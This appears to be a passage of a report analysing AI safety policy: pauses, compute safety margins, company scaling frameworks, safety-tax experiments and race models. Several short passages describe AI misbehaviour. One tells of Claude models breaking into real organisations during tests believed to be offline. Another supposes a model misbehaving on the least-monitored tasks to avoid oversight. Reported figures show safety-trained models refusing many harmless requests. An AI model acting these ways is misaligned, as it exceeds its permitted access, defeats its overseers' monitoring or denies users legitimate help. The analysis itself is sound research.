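A pause can also leave society with fewer options later. Bostrom warns that if it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters more. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, progress could be explosive once it ends, and society would have had no practice with weaker systems. A temporary pause might also become a permanent ban, for example if the people in charge find another short delay attractive each time the launch date arrives.

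In the three-option example, a permanent ban is worth zero. Finding out the true risk first is worth 91.5 points, so if the pause has a chance k of never ending, waiting is worth 91.5 × (1 − k). Full speed is worth 79 points, so waiting is better only if k is below about 14 percent, even if the pause has no other downside. With the test that is right four times out of five, k has to be below about 8 percent.

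Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that anyone who believes transformative AI is possible should favour radical efforts to keep society's options open. Their argument is strongest for measures that improve what a government knows and how quickly it can act, such as the ability to test models itself, because these keep both a pause and a launch possible. A pause keeps a launch possible only if the pause can end, which is a reason to decide at the start what evidence it is meant to produce and which results would allow development to resume.

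## How large a safety margin should developers keep?

A developer that keeps improving its models while it learns about them has to stop before they become dangerous, without knowing exactly when that will be. Engineers have long handled this problem with a safety factor, which is a structure's strength divided by the largest load it should have to bear. Aircraft rules in the US and Europe set the factor at 1.5 for most structures. The ropes that hold up a passenger lift often have a factor of around ten. An airliner built with that factor would be too heavy to fly, so manufacturers make up for the smaller one with careful testing and inspection. A single factor covers strong gusts, weak metal and mistakes in the calculations, so engineers don't need to estimate a probability for each.

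For complicated systems, regulators often set numerical limits on risk instead. A system failure that would destroy a large airliner should have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived this figure from past accidents. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and system failures had caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible failures of this kind and divided that rate equally among them. The figure of a hundred was a guess, but airlines fly tens of millions of hours a year, so a large error would soon show up in the accident records.

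Nuclear regulators have much less experience to check their limits against. A common American benchmark is that severe damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima severely damaged five cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one per 4,000. Most of the world's reactors never had to meet the American benchmark, so the comparison is rough. But a calculated risk can be within the limit only because the calculation leaves out what eventually goes wrong. At Fukushima, a single tsunami knocked out the backup power of several reactors, a danger the plant's safety analysis had badly underestimated.

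Conservation economists use a safety margin for irreversible losses. In 1952 Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a safe minimum standard for resources such as fish stocks, which may never recover once they fall below a critical level. He argued that society should keep each resource above that level without first calculating the value of everything it might lose. In 1978 Richard Bishop applied the standard to endangered species but made an exception for cases where the cost is unacceptably large, which maximin does not. He left it to politics to decide which costs are unacceptable. In 1991 he and Richard Ready showed that worst-case reasoning could favour either saving a species or losing it, depending on how the analyst sets up the problem. The standard therefore rests on a judgement that irreversible losses deserve special protection, which people can share without agreeing on any probabilities.

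### A limit and a factor for error

A margin rule for AI needs two numbers. One is a limit, the highest risk that the decision-maker will accept, which could come from a legal risk ceiling. The other is a factor that allows for error in the risk estimate. The decision-maker multiplies each option's estimated risk by the factor, rules out any option that goes over the limit, and picks the most valuable of the rest. With a limit of 1 percent, the base case of the three-option example gives:

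| Factor for error | Full speed | Safeguarded development | Halt | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.25% | 0% | Full speed |
| 3 | 3% | 0.75% | 0% | Safeguards |
| 5 | 5% | 1.25% | 0% | Halt |

The choice moves from safeguards to a halt when the factor passes four. A decision-maker who uses a factor of five gives up safeguarded development, which has an expected value of 74.8 points, for a halt worth nothing. Even if the true risk were five times the estimate, safeguarded development would be worth 54 points. Under Bishop's condition, the decision-maker could reject the halt because it gives up too much value to avoid such a small breach of the limit.

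Developers can base the factor on how uncertain their risk estimate is. Suppose the estimate's errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of two. The true risk is then within a factor of two of the estimate about two-thirds of the time. A factor of about three would cover the true risk 95 percent of the time, and a factor of five would cover it 99 percent of the time.

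Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are much less accurate than that. If the true risk could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percent, a decision-maker whose best estimate is 1 percent needs a safety factor of about ten, and with that factor even safeguarded development fails the test. A safety margin works better when it is applied to something developers can measure, such as a model's capabilities or the computing power used to train it.

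### A margin in compute

AI companies often measure progress in effective compute, which adjusts the computing power used to train a model for improvements in algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the computing power, effective compute doubles. Suppose a developer has estimated the level of effective compute at which its models would become dangerous. It needs to stop below that level because its models keep improving between tests and because its estimate may be too high.

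Let g be the growth in effective compute between tests, s the standard deviation of the error as a factor, and z the number of standard deviations the developer wants to allow for. The margin, M, is the estimated danger level divided by the highest level at which the developer may carry on until the next test:

M = g × s^z

For example, suppose growth between tests is fourfold and the error has a standard deviation of a factor of two. For a 5 percent chance of crossing the danger level undetected, z is 1.645, so M is 4 × 2^1.645, or about 12. Jones estimates that compute and algorithms together grow about tenfold a year, so this margin equals a little over a year of growth.

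| Chance of crossing unseen | Allowance for error | Margin | Time given up | Margin with fat tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.1× | 12.5× | 1.1 years | 10× |
| 1% | 5× | 20× | 1.3 years | 25× |
| 0.1% | 8.5× | 34× | 1.5 years | 240× |

A developer that keeps a safety margin gives up the time between when it stops and when it would have reached the estimated danger level. It can resume once better safeguards raise that level or better evidence shows the level was higher than it thought.

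The first margins in the table assume normally distributed errors on a logarithmic scale. The last column keeps the same standard deviation but uses a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has fat tails like the one in Weitzman's argument. Fat tails make little difference if the developer accepts a 5 percent chance of stopping too late, but at 0.1 percent they make the margin seven times as large and increase the time the developer gives up to 2.4 years. The margin needed to be almost certain of stopping in time therefore depends on the part of the distribution the developer knows least about. Underestimating the typical error matters at every level of risk. If the standard deviation is actually a factor of three, even a 5 percent chance of stopping too late requires a margin of 24.

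The acceptable chance of crossing unseen should depend on how likely such a crossing is to end in catastrophe. If one in five would, a 5 percent chance of crossing produces a 1 percent risk of catastrophe. If every crossing would end in catastrophe, the developer needs the 1 percent row to keep the risk at 1 percent.

Better testing lets a developer keep more capability for the same protection. Testing at every doubling instead of every fourfold increase would reduce the margin from 12.5 to about 6, and cutting the typical error from a factor of two to 1.4 would reduce it to about 7. Either improvement would save at least three months of progress. But more frequent tests can be worse ones. Anthropic explains in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it lengthened one of its testing intervals from three months to six because its teams were putting frequent tests ahead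 of thorough ones. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, doubling the interval would have to cut the typical error from a factor of two to about 1.4 to be worthwhile.

### When progress speeds up

A safety margin fixed in compute gives developers less time as progress accelerates. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated Anthropic and found that capabilities at the company had advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The estimate is uncertain, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

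Doubling the pace of progress squares the annual growth factor, because two years of growth then fit into one. In Anthropic's example, effective compute that would normally grow ninefold a year would grow 81-fold. Tenfold growth would likewise become a hundredfold, and the 12.5-fold margin would equal less than seven months of progress instead of 1.1 years. The developer would then give up less time by stopping at the margin, but it would also have less time to prepare safeguards if it continued.

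Faster progress also makes tests at fixed dates less useful. Over six months, effective compute grows about threefold at the old pace and tenfold at the new one. To keep the chance of crossing the threshold undetected at 5 percent, a developer that tests twice a year would have to raise its margin from about 10 to 31.

### What the companies promised

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both started with numerical safety margins. Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, combined tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute with a sixfold buffer. Because effective compute could grow fourfold between tests, only a factor of 1.5 was left for error. If estimates of the danger level were typically off by a factor of two, a model that only just passed one test would have had about a 28 percent chance of crossing that level before the next. To reduce that chance to 5 percent, Anthropic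 would have had to estimate the danger level to within a factor of about 1.28 most of the time.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, left no room for error if the forum post *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* describes it correctly. According to the post, the framework called for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and a safety buffer of at least sixfold, so growth between tests could use up the whole buffer. If the estimate of the buffer is as likely to be too high as too low, a model that uses it all up has a 50 percent chance of crossing the danger threshold undetected. Google DeepMind estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. OpenAI planned a smaller interval in its December 2023 framework, testing again whenever effective compute had more than doubled.

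All three companies also promised to act when a model came too close. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. Google DeepMind would pause further work or take other steps, such as more precise tests. OpenAI would release nothing above "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025).

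The companies' current frameworks are much less precise about margins. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, with extra analysis when it releases a much more capable model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) retains a "safety buffer" but does not give its size. The company sets alert thresholds to warn it if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and it may test more often or move the thresholds if progress speeds up. It may also raise an alert threshold if a model reaches it but still seems far from the critical level.

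OpenAI now allows itself to release "high" risk models with suitable safeguards. Fortune reported that the company would consider releasing a "critical" one if a rival had already released a similar model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI for not specifying how confident it must be that its safeguards work. In terms of the margin rule, OpenAI has set a limit without a factor for error.

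### Why the commitments changed

Anthropic said it dropped its sixfold buffer in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure. That casts doubt on the number six, but it's a poor reason to have no number, because greater uncertainty about the danger level calls for a larger margin. Anthropic replaced the buffer with a requirement to show that its models were "sufficiently far" from each threshold, which may work better if the people who judge the case are strict.

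Anthropic made the larger change in February 2026 because of competition. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In the 2026 policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It still promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, or if all its competitors have strong safety measures and it has not caught up with them.

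Google DeepMind similarly notes that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant companies adopt them. This is a reason to make a pause depend on what rivals do, but not a reason for a company to stop publishing how close it thinks its models are to danger, since governments can use that warning even if the company keeps developing the models.

The companies still slow down in practice. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training and a hold on its largest planned run. One cause was preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI applied its strictest security rules on that possibility alone, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed in September that the model had reached the level. Acting before the evidence was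 conclusive gave OpenAI some of the protection that a safety margin would. But the evidence came from Astra itself, so the company already had the dangerous capability by the time it was warned.

In November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its newest model so researchers could develop more protections, and chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay could last longer if progress was unsatisfactory by January (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Six weeks equals a margin of about 1.3 times at tenfold growth a year, or 1.7 times at hundredfold growth. Such a delay can be long enough to fix a known fault, but it is too short to allow for a twofold error in estimating where the danger begins.

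### A threshold with no margin

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how little margin can remain when a company measures right up to the limit. The company considers the threshold met if it observes or expects progress at twice the pace it would have without much help from AI, and automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the increase. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the report's private version.

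METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking they had not. A range of 1.3 to 3 means the estimate could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so a measurement of 1.97 can't show whether the true figure is above or below 2. To allow for that error, Anthropic would have had to treat 1.3 as the warning level.

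On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It had already admitted that it noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards. Acting on a forecast is sensible when measurements lag behind events, and it serves the same purpose as a safety margin. But outsiders can't check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster.

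### Legal thresholds as crude margins

Laws need a test that regulators can apply before anyone has studied a model, and several use the amount of computation that went into training it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. Developers who cross these thresholds have duties such as assessing and reporting risks, but they don't have to stop development. The thresholds are crude safety margins, because legislators set them to flag models for closer inspection before a model is clearly dangerous.

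A fixed compute threshold becomes less protective as algorithms improve. In Anthropic's example, algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, after about two years, 10²⁵ calculations can produce a model that once would have needed 10²⁶, and a law that started with a tenfold margin would have none left. More models that are harmless will also cross the threshold as chips get cheaper. The European Commission can change the threshold and can apply the rules to individual models below it, but this helps only if it acts quickly enough.

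Compute has a clear advantage over tests of ability because a developer can estimate it before training begins and a regulator can check it against the hardware used. It is a sensible way to choose which models to test. It works much less well as the final measure of danger, since two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in hacking ability, and later training or better tools can make either more dangerous.

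### Can anyone set the factor?

Testing ability directly avoids the problem with compute, but the developer still needs a margin. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies, found that most describe dangerous levels of capability and compare their test results with those levels. Tests can miss abilities that users later discover, and this error doesn't average out. If tests consistently underestimate models' capability by half, measured in effective compute, the developer has to double its margin on top of any allowance for random error.

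Dangerous abilities could also appear abruptly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its risk assessment. If they do appear abruptly, the table's fat-tailed column is a better guide, though nobody has enough evidence to say how fat the tail should be. Aviation's one-in-a-billion standard would be meaningless here, because it would require a margin of about 256 with normal errors and more than 10¹⁷⁰ with fat-tailed ones.

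Companies also have a reason to move a threshold when keeping it becomes burdensome. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects them to do so whenever crossing one seems harmless, but also to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds miss. Anthropic has revised its definition of automated research several times and concedes that the threshold has been hard to put into practice. Some revisions are reasonable, because a definition is no protection if it captures the wrong thing. A review of *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* makes a related criticism, that the company relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

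These problems would be just as serious under expected value or robust control, which also depend on how dangerous a model is. A margin requires less information than either. The developer needs an estimate of the danger level, its usual error and the growth between tests, but doesn't have to assign a probability to every outcome or a value to human extinction. Publishing those three figures before each round of tests would let outsiders see whether a later change came from new evidence or from the cost of stopping.

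## How much capability do safety measures cost?

A developer that stops short of a danger level gives up everything beyond it. Most other safety measures take a smaller share of what a system can do. The usual way to measure the loss is to compare a safe system with the best unsafe one the same developer could have built:

safety tax = 1 − (capability of the safe system ÷ capability of the unsafe one)

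In the three-option example, if all goes well, full speed is worth 100 points and safeguarded development is worth 80, so the tax is 20 percent.

Safety measures may make a model score lower on tests of reasoning or coding, cost more to train or run, refuse legitimate requests, or arrive late. Some of these losses are easy to convert into others. If safeguards make a model 25 percent more expensive to run, a customer with a fixed budget gets 80 percent as much work from it, which is again a tax of 20 percent. A delay is harder to convert, because a model with much less effective compute may be only slightly less capable.

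In *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), the AI researcher Paul Christiano separates two ways of dealing with the alignment tax. One is to get developers to accept it, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by designing algorithms that are easier to align with human intentions or finding ways to align existing ones.

### A tax that changes with capability

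How much anyone can reduce the safety tax depends on the kind of problem. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests treating the tax as a function of capability. If C is everything spent so far on making a technology more capable, and S is the total spending needed to keep it safe at that level of capability, the tax is S/C.

Some problems need solving only once. Builders who have learned to use fire-resistant materials can use them in much larger buildings, so S stops rising and the tax shrinks towards zero. Computer security is different, because each advance in computing gives attackers new openings and defenders have to keep spending. A technology may also have a dangerous middle range, where the tax peaks before falling to a lower permanent level. These made-up figures show S/C in each case:

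| Spending on capability so far | Solved once | Permanent cost | Dangerous middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 10% | 10% |

Cotton-Barratt expects AI to be most dangerous when systems are mildly to moderately more intelligent than people. Weaker systems have few ways to threaten humanity, and by the time much stronger ones exist, researchers should have worked out how to build them safely. In between, AI may speed up capability research more than safety research, partly because progress in capability is easier to score automatically.

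He isn't very confident in this picture, and the fall after the peak is its least certain part. If safety research needs philosophical judgement that AI systems are slow to acquire, the tax could stay high. But even a short peak would leave a developer that spends a steady 10 percent on safety with too little. In the last column, it would have spent a total of 100 when it needed 500.

### What experiments have found

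The first measurements date from 2021 and 2022, when developers began training language models to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT models got worse at translation and reading comprehension, and the company recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary text back into the training. Anthropic found that small models lost ability while larger ones lost little or improved. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), model merging, which combines the parameters of different versions of a model, performed best in a later comparison of remedies, though a slight loss remained.

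Those models are now obsolete. Newer ones write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and safety training can disrupt it. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples of how to handle harmful questions. The paper did this once with short, fixed refusals and once with SafeChain, a dataset of answers that reason at length first. It then tested the model on mathematics, advanced science and 1,000 unseen harmful questions.

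Before safety training, the model averaged 63.4 percent accuracy on the tests and gave harmful answers to 60.4 percent of harmful questions. Training on short refusals cut harmful answers to 0.8 percent, but it also cut accuracy by 49 percent, to 32.5 percent. That is lower than the 40.8 percent the original language model scored before it was trained to reason. Training on SafeChain cut accuracy by only 11 percent, to 56.3 percent, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8 percent of harmful questions.

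Among the other models in the study, safety gains and reasoning losses didn't always go together. SafeChain cut the science score of a model called LIMO32B from 49.5 to 41.4 percent and made its harmful answers slightly more common. A model from the DeepSeek family lost only one point in science, though its harmful answers also fell less, from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. Another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers, so Huang and colleagues guessed that safety training does less damage when the training text resembles the model's own writing.

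In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this guess by having a smaller model rephrase the safety examples in its own words before training on them. Training on the original short refusals cut the model's accuracy from 57.8 to 18.5 percent, while training on the rephrased ones cut it only to 48.7 percent. But the rephrased examples gave less protection. On a set of prompts that includes attempts to trick the model, 8.8 percent of its answers were unsafe, compared with 1.2 percent after training on the original refusals. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) describes another remedy, confining the safety training to a small set of added parameters. The model became about as safe as with full training and kept most of its reasoning ability.

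Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, remove the conflict between safety and reasoning at each step of training. They calculate one direction of change that would improve safety, g_s, and another that would improve reasoning, g_r. When the two partly oppose each other, so that their inner product g_s · g_r is negative, they replace the safety direction with

g_s − [(g_s · g_r)/|g_r|²] × g_r

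This removes the part of the safety change that would harm reasoning. The rest is at right angles to g_r, so a small enough step in that direction has almost no effect on reasoning. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8 percent, while average performance on mathematics, coding and general knowledge barely changed.

| Study | Model size (parameters) | Safety training | Score before | Score after | Safety tax |
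|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 32 billion | Short refusals | 63.4 | 32.5 | 49% |
| Huang and colleagues | 32 billion | Reasoned answers | 63.4 | 56.3 | 11% |
| Xie and colleagues | 7 billion | Short refusals | 57.8 | 18.5 | 68% |
| Xie and colleagues | 7 billion | Rephrased refusals | 57.8 | 48.7 | 16% |
| Sun and colleagues | 7 billion | Conflict removed | 65.5 | 64.8 | 1% |
| Sun and colleagues | 14 billion | Conflict removed | 73.4 | 73.8 | 0% |

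Sun and colleagues say that their method effectively eliminates the safety tax, but they define the tax as a loss of reasoning performance. With their method, the 7-billion-parameter model wrongly refused 22.3 percent of harmless questions that look dangerous, up from 4.7 percent, even with extra training to prevent such refusals. Without that training, it refused 47.7 percent. Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals, because these tests consist of confusing cases. The score on one of the coding tests also fell from 39.8 to 33.7 percent, which the average does not show.

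These experiments briefly trained fairly small open models, so they measure the capability lost with particular methods and can't show how much loss is unavoidable. Much of the 68 percent loss was avoidable, since rephrasing the same examples cut it to 16 percent. We can infer little from any of these results about a future peak, when the problem may be harder than teaching a model to refuse.

### Removing one dangerous skill

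Developers can also try to remove a single dangerous skill and keep the rest. Moonshot's attempt to do this with Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill is unusually well documented. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the skill had grown as a side effect of general training. Moonshot traced it to security material in the training data and security tasks in a later stage of training. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks, and the model scored 81 percent on a hacking test instead of 90.5 percent. The test gives the model a program's source code, the finished program, a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing.

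By the ratio above, the tax on hacking ability was 10.5 percent. The cuts seem to have left other coding ability intact. Moonshot's announcement on the Kimi blog reports a score of 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra. But a version without the cuts might have scored higher, so this doesn't show that they had no effect on other coding ability.

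Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills brought a modest gain in safety. They cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since the previous model, K3, which scored 33.3 percent on the hacking test (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Attackers could already download a model slightly better at hacking, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7 percent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the released model matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks.

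Moonshot had the narrower aim of not extending what freely available models can do. By that standard the cuts worked, since the uncut version would have beaten DeepSeek's model and the released one doesn't. But anyone can download the weights and try to train the missing knowledge back in, so the protection may not last.

### Concentrating the tax on dangerous tasks

A safeguard that applies to everything a model does has to be cheap. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a forum post, argues that developers could get much of the benefit by reserving expensive treatment for the few tasks where a mistake could be catastrophic. The treatment might be a slower system that people have vetted much more heavily. If a share s of tasks needs treatment that costs k times as much, total cost is multiplied by

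1 + s(k − 1)

If 1 percent of tasks need safety measures that make them ten times as expensive, total cost rises by only 9 percent. If one task in 1,000 needs measures that make it 100 times as expensive, total cost rises by about 10 percent.

Anthropic has saved money in a similar way on the classifiers that screen its models' conversations. The version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run a model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) runs a check that needs very little computing on every exchange and uses a stronger classifier as a second stage. It adds only 3.5 percent as much computing as the previous system did, which would be less than 1 percent of the computing needed to run the model if the previous system still added 23.7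 percent.

The new system refuses 0.05 percent of traffic, but those refusals may affect very few people. If legitimate researchers working close to a forbidden subject accounted for one conversation in 1,000 and received all the refusals, the system would refuse half of their conversations.

Applying safety measures only to dangerous tasks requires knowing which tasks are dangerous. Suppose 1 percent are, and a screening program catches 90 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. If the measures make a task ten times as expensive to run, total cost rises by 53 percent, compared with 9 percent under perfect screening, and a tenth of the dangerous tasks still run without the measures. False alarms account for most of the added cost because harmless tasks outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent, total cost would rise by about 13 percent.

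That difference changes the decision in the three-option example. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent, treatment removes three quarters of the risk from the tasks it reaches, and output falls in proportion to cost. Full speed is then worth 79 points, while safeguards are worth about 82 with 0.5 percent false alarms and about 59 with 5 percent. The screening program has to keep false alarms below about 1 percent to be worth using.

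Some dangerous tasks are easy to recognise. When a commenter on the post asked what the "top" 1 percent of tasks meant, the reply gave the example of changing a live database, especially one belonging to a nuclear weapons programme. Companies can also route the dangerous steps through a few places, just as they give only a few employees access to the bank account.

Other dangers come from how a model behaves during a task that looks safe. When Claude models broke into real organisations in 2026, Anthropic believed it was running tests with no internet access, so a screen that sorted tasks by apparent danger would probably have let those tests through. A model trying to avoid oversight would also have reason to misbehave during the tasks that are monitored least. Concentrating safety measures on tasks that look dangerous suits known kinds of misuse and obviously important decisions, but other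 tasks still need some monitoring.

### Why competition erodes the tax

Even a small loss of capability from safety measures can be too much for a company whose rivals skip them. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a model of the race to build AI, a developer that follows safety procedures pays for them and moves more slowly than one that ignores them.

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, works out how far this pressure could reduce safety. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI won't cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

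Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing just under s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore cuts corners whenever

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which means s > Δ/e

The leader can't choose a safety level above Δ/e without losing the race, where Δ is its lead and e is how bad each team thinks a rival's victory would be relative to a disaster. If the lead is 0.2 and each team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With the same lead, the chance is 60 percent if e is 0.5, and the leader can be completely safe if e is 0.2 or less. If two teams are evenly matched, both choose a safety level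 of zero.

Real developers do pay for some safety when their rivals are close, partly because customers want it. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, allow for this in a model where developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. If X_p and X_s are the amounts they use for each, performance is p = B × X_p^β and the odds against a disaster are

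s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive computing power is, and α and β measure how quickly extra computing power improves safety and performance. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. It can be low or negative for a product like a self-driving car, which few people would buy if it weren't safe.

Doubling both kinds of spending multiplies the odds against disaster by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, the odds improve by 19 percent when θ is 0.5 and worsen by 16 percent when θ is 1.5. More expensive computing power therefore makes identical developers safer only when θ exceeds α/β. In Cotton-Barratt's dangerous middle, θ would be high, so cheap computing power would add to the danger.

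Subsidising one developer can also help, but only if the subsidy is very large. A developer with an overwhelming advantage can stop worrying about its rivals and spend heavily on safety. A small advantage may make things worse, because the others take more risks to catch up. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's summary of the work, concludes that changing prices alone isn't especially promising and that discounts for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better. Such discounts also seem preferable to creating a monopoly over a technology this powerful.

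It is less clear whether developers should reveal their progress. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. Jensen and colleagues cite later work in which openness reduces the risk, except in very hostile races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), racing encourages secrecy anyway, which makes it harder to debate the risks publicly.

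People behave somewhat like the teams in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, better-paid unsafe kind. The unsafe choice built up a private risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Participants' choices reflected their attitudes to risk, but also their early decisions, what their opponent did and the fear of falling behind. Real developers may have even less reason to hold back, because the risk they create falls partly on others.

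In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in a developer's or country's own interest. It argues that people overestimate what the winner gains, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. This is a good argument against starting a race, but it is less useful to a company whose rivals are already racing and won't stop if it does.

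### Pledges to reserve a share for safety

A developer can try to resist this pressure by committing a share of its resources in advance. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Both leaders of the team left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Jan Leike, one of the leaders, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team never received anything close to the promised share.

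Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the promised computing power would have become a smaller share of the company's total, because OpenAI based the amount on what it had in 2023. If that total had tripled every year, the share would have fallen to about 2 percent after two years.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers, makes a larger proposal, that AI companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Spending a third this way leaves two thirds for capability, so safety spending would equal 50 percent of capability spending, which would just cover the peak in the made-up table.

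Moving these shares to safety delays a developer only a little while computing power and algorithms improve quickly. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer that moves 20 percent of its computing power from capability to safety falls about five weeks behind where it would have been. Moving a third puts it about two months behind. These figures assume that growth continues at the same pace. If having less computing power also slows the discovery of better algorithms, the gap will widen.

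A company several months ahead of its rivals could devote either share to safety and keep its lead, but a company level with its rivals would probably fall behind. Outsiders would also need to know what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer in some ways and helps it sell, so a company could meet much of its quota with work it would have done anyway.

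## How long a delay is worth its cost?

Moving a fifth or a third of a company's computing power to safety work delays its systems by weeks or months, while a long pause would delay them by years. Those years could make the eventual launch safer, but people would keep dying in the meantime, and a war or a pandemic could come first.

The simplest model of this tradeoff is one from 2021 by Binder, which Bostrom cites in his review of earlier work. Let P be the probability that launching superintelligence today would end in catastrophe, and suppose that safety research makes P fall at a rate r. Let m be the background hazard, the yearly chance that something else destroys us first. The only goal is to survive until a successful launch, and after t years the chance of that is

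e^(−mt) × (1 − P)

Waiting slightly longer lowers the launch risk at a rate of r × P. It also exposes us to the background hazard, which costs us something only if the launch would have succeeded. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

r × P > m × (1 − P)

and the best time to launch is when P has fallen to m/(r + m).

Suppose the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls at a continuous rate of 20 percent a year. If m counts ordinary deaths, Bostrom puts it at 2.5 percent a year, which matches an average of 40 remaining years of life. The best time to launch is then after 7.5 years, when the risk has fallen to 11 percent. If m counts only human extinction from other causes, at 0.1 percent a year, the best time is after 23 years, when the risk has fallen to 0.5 percent.

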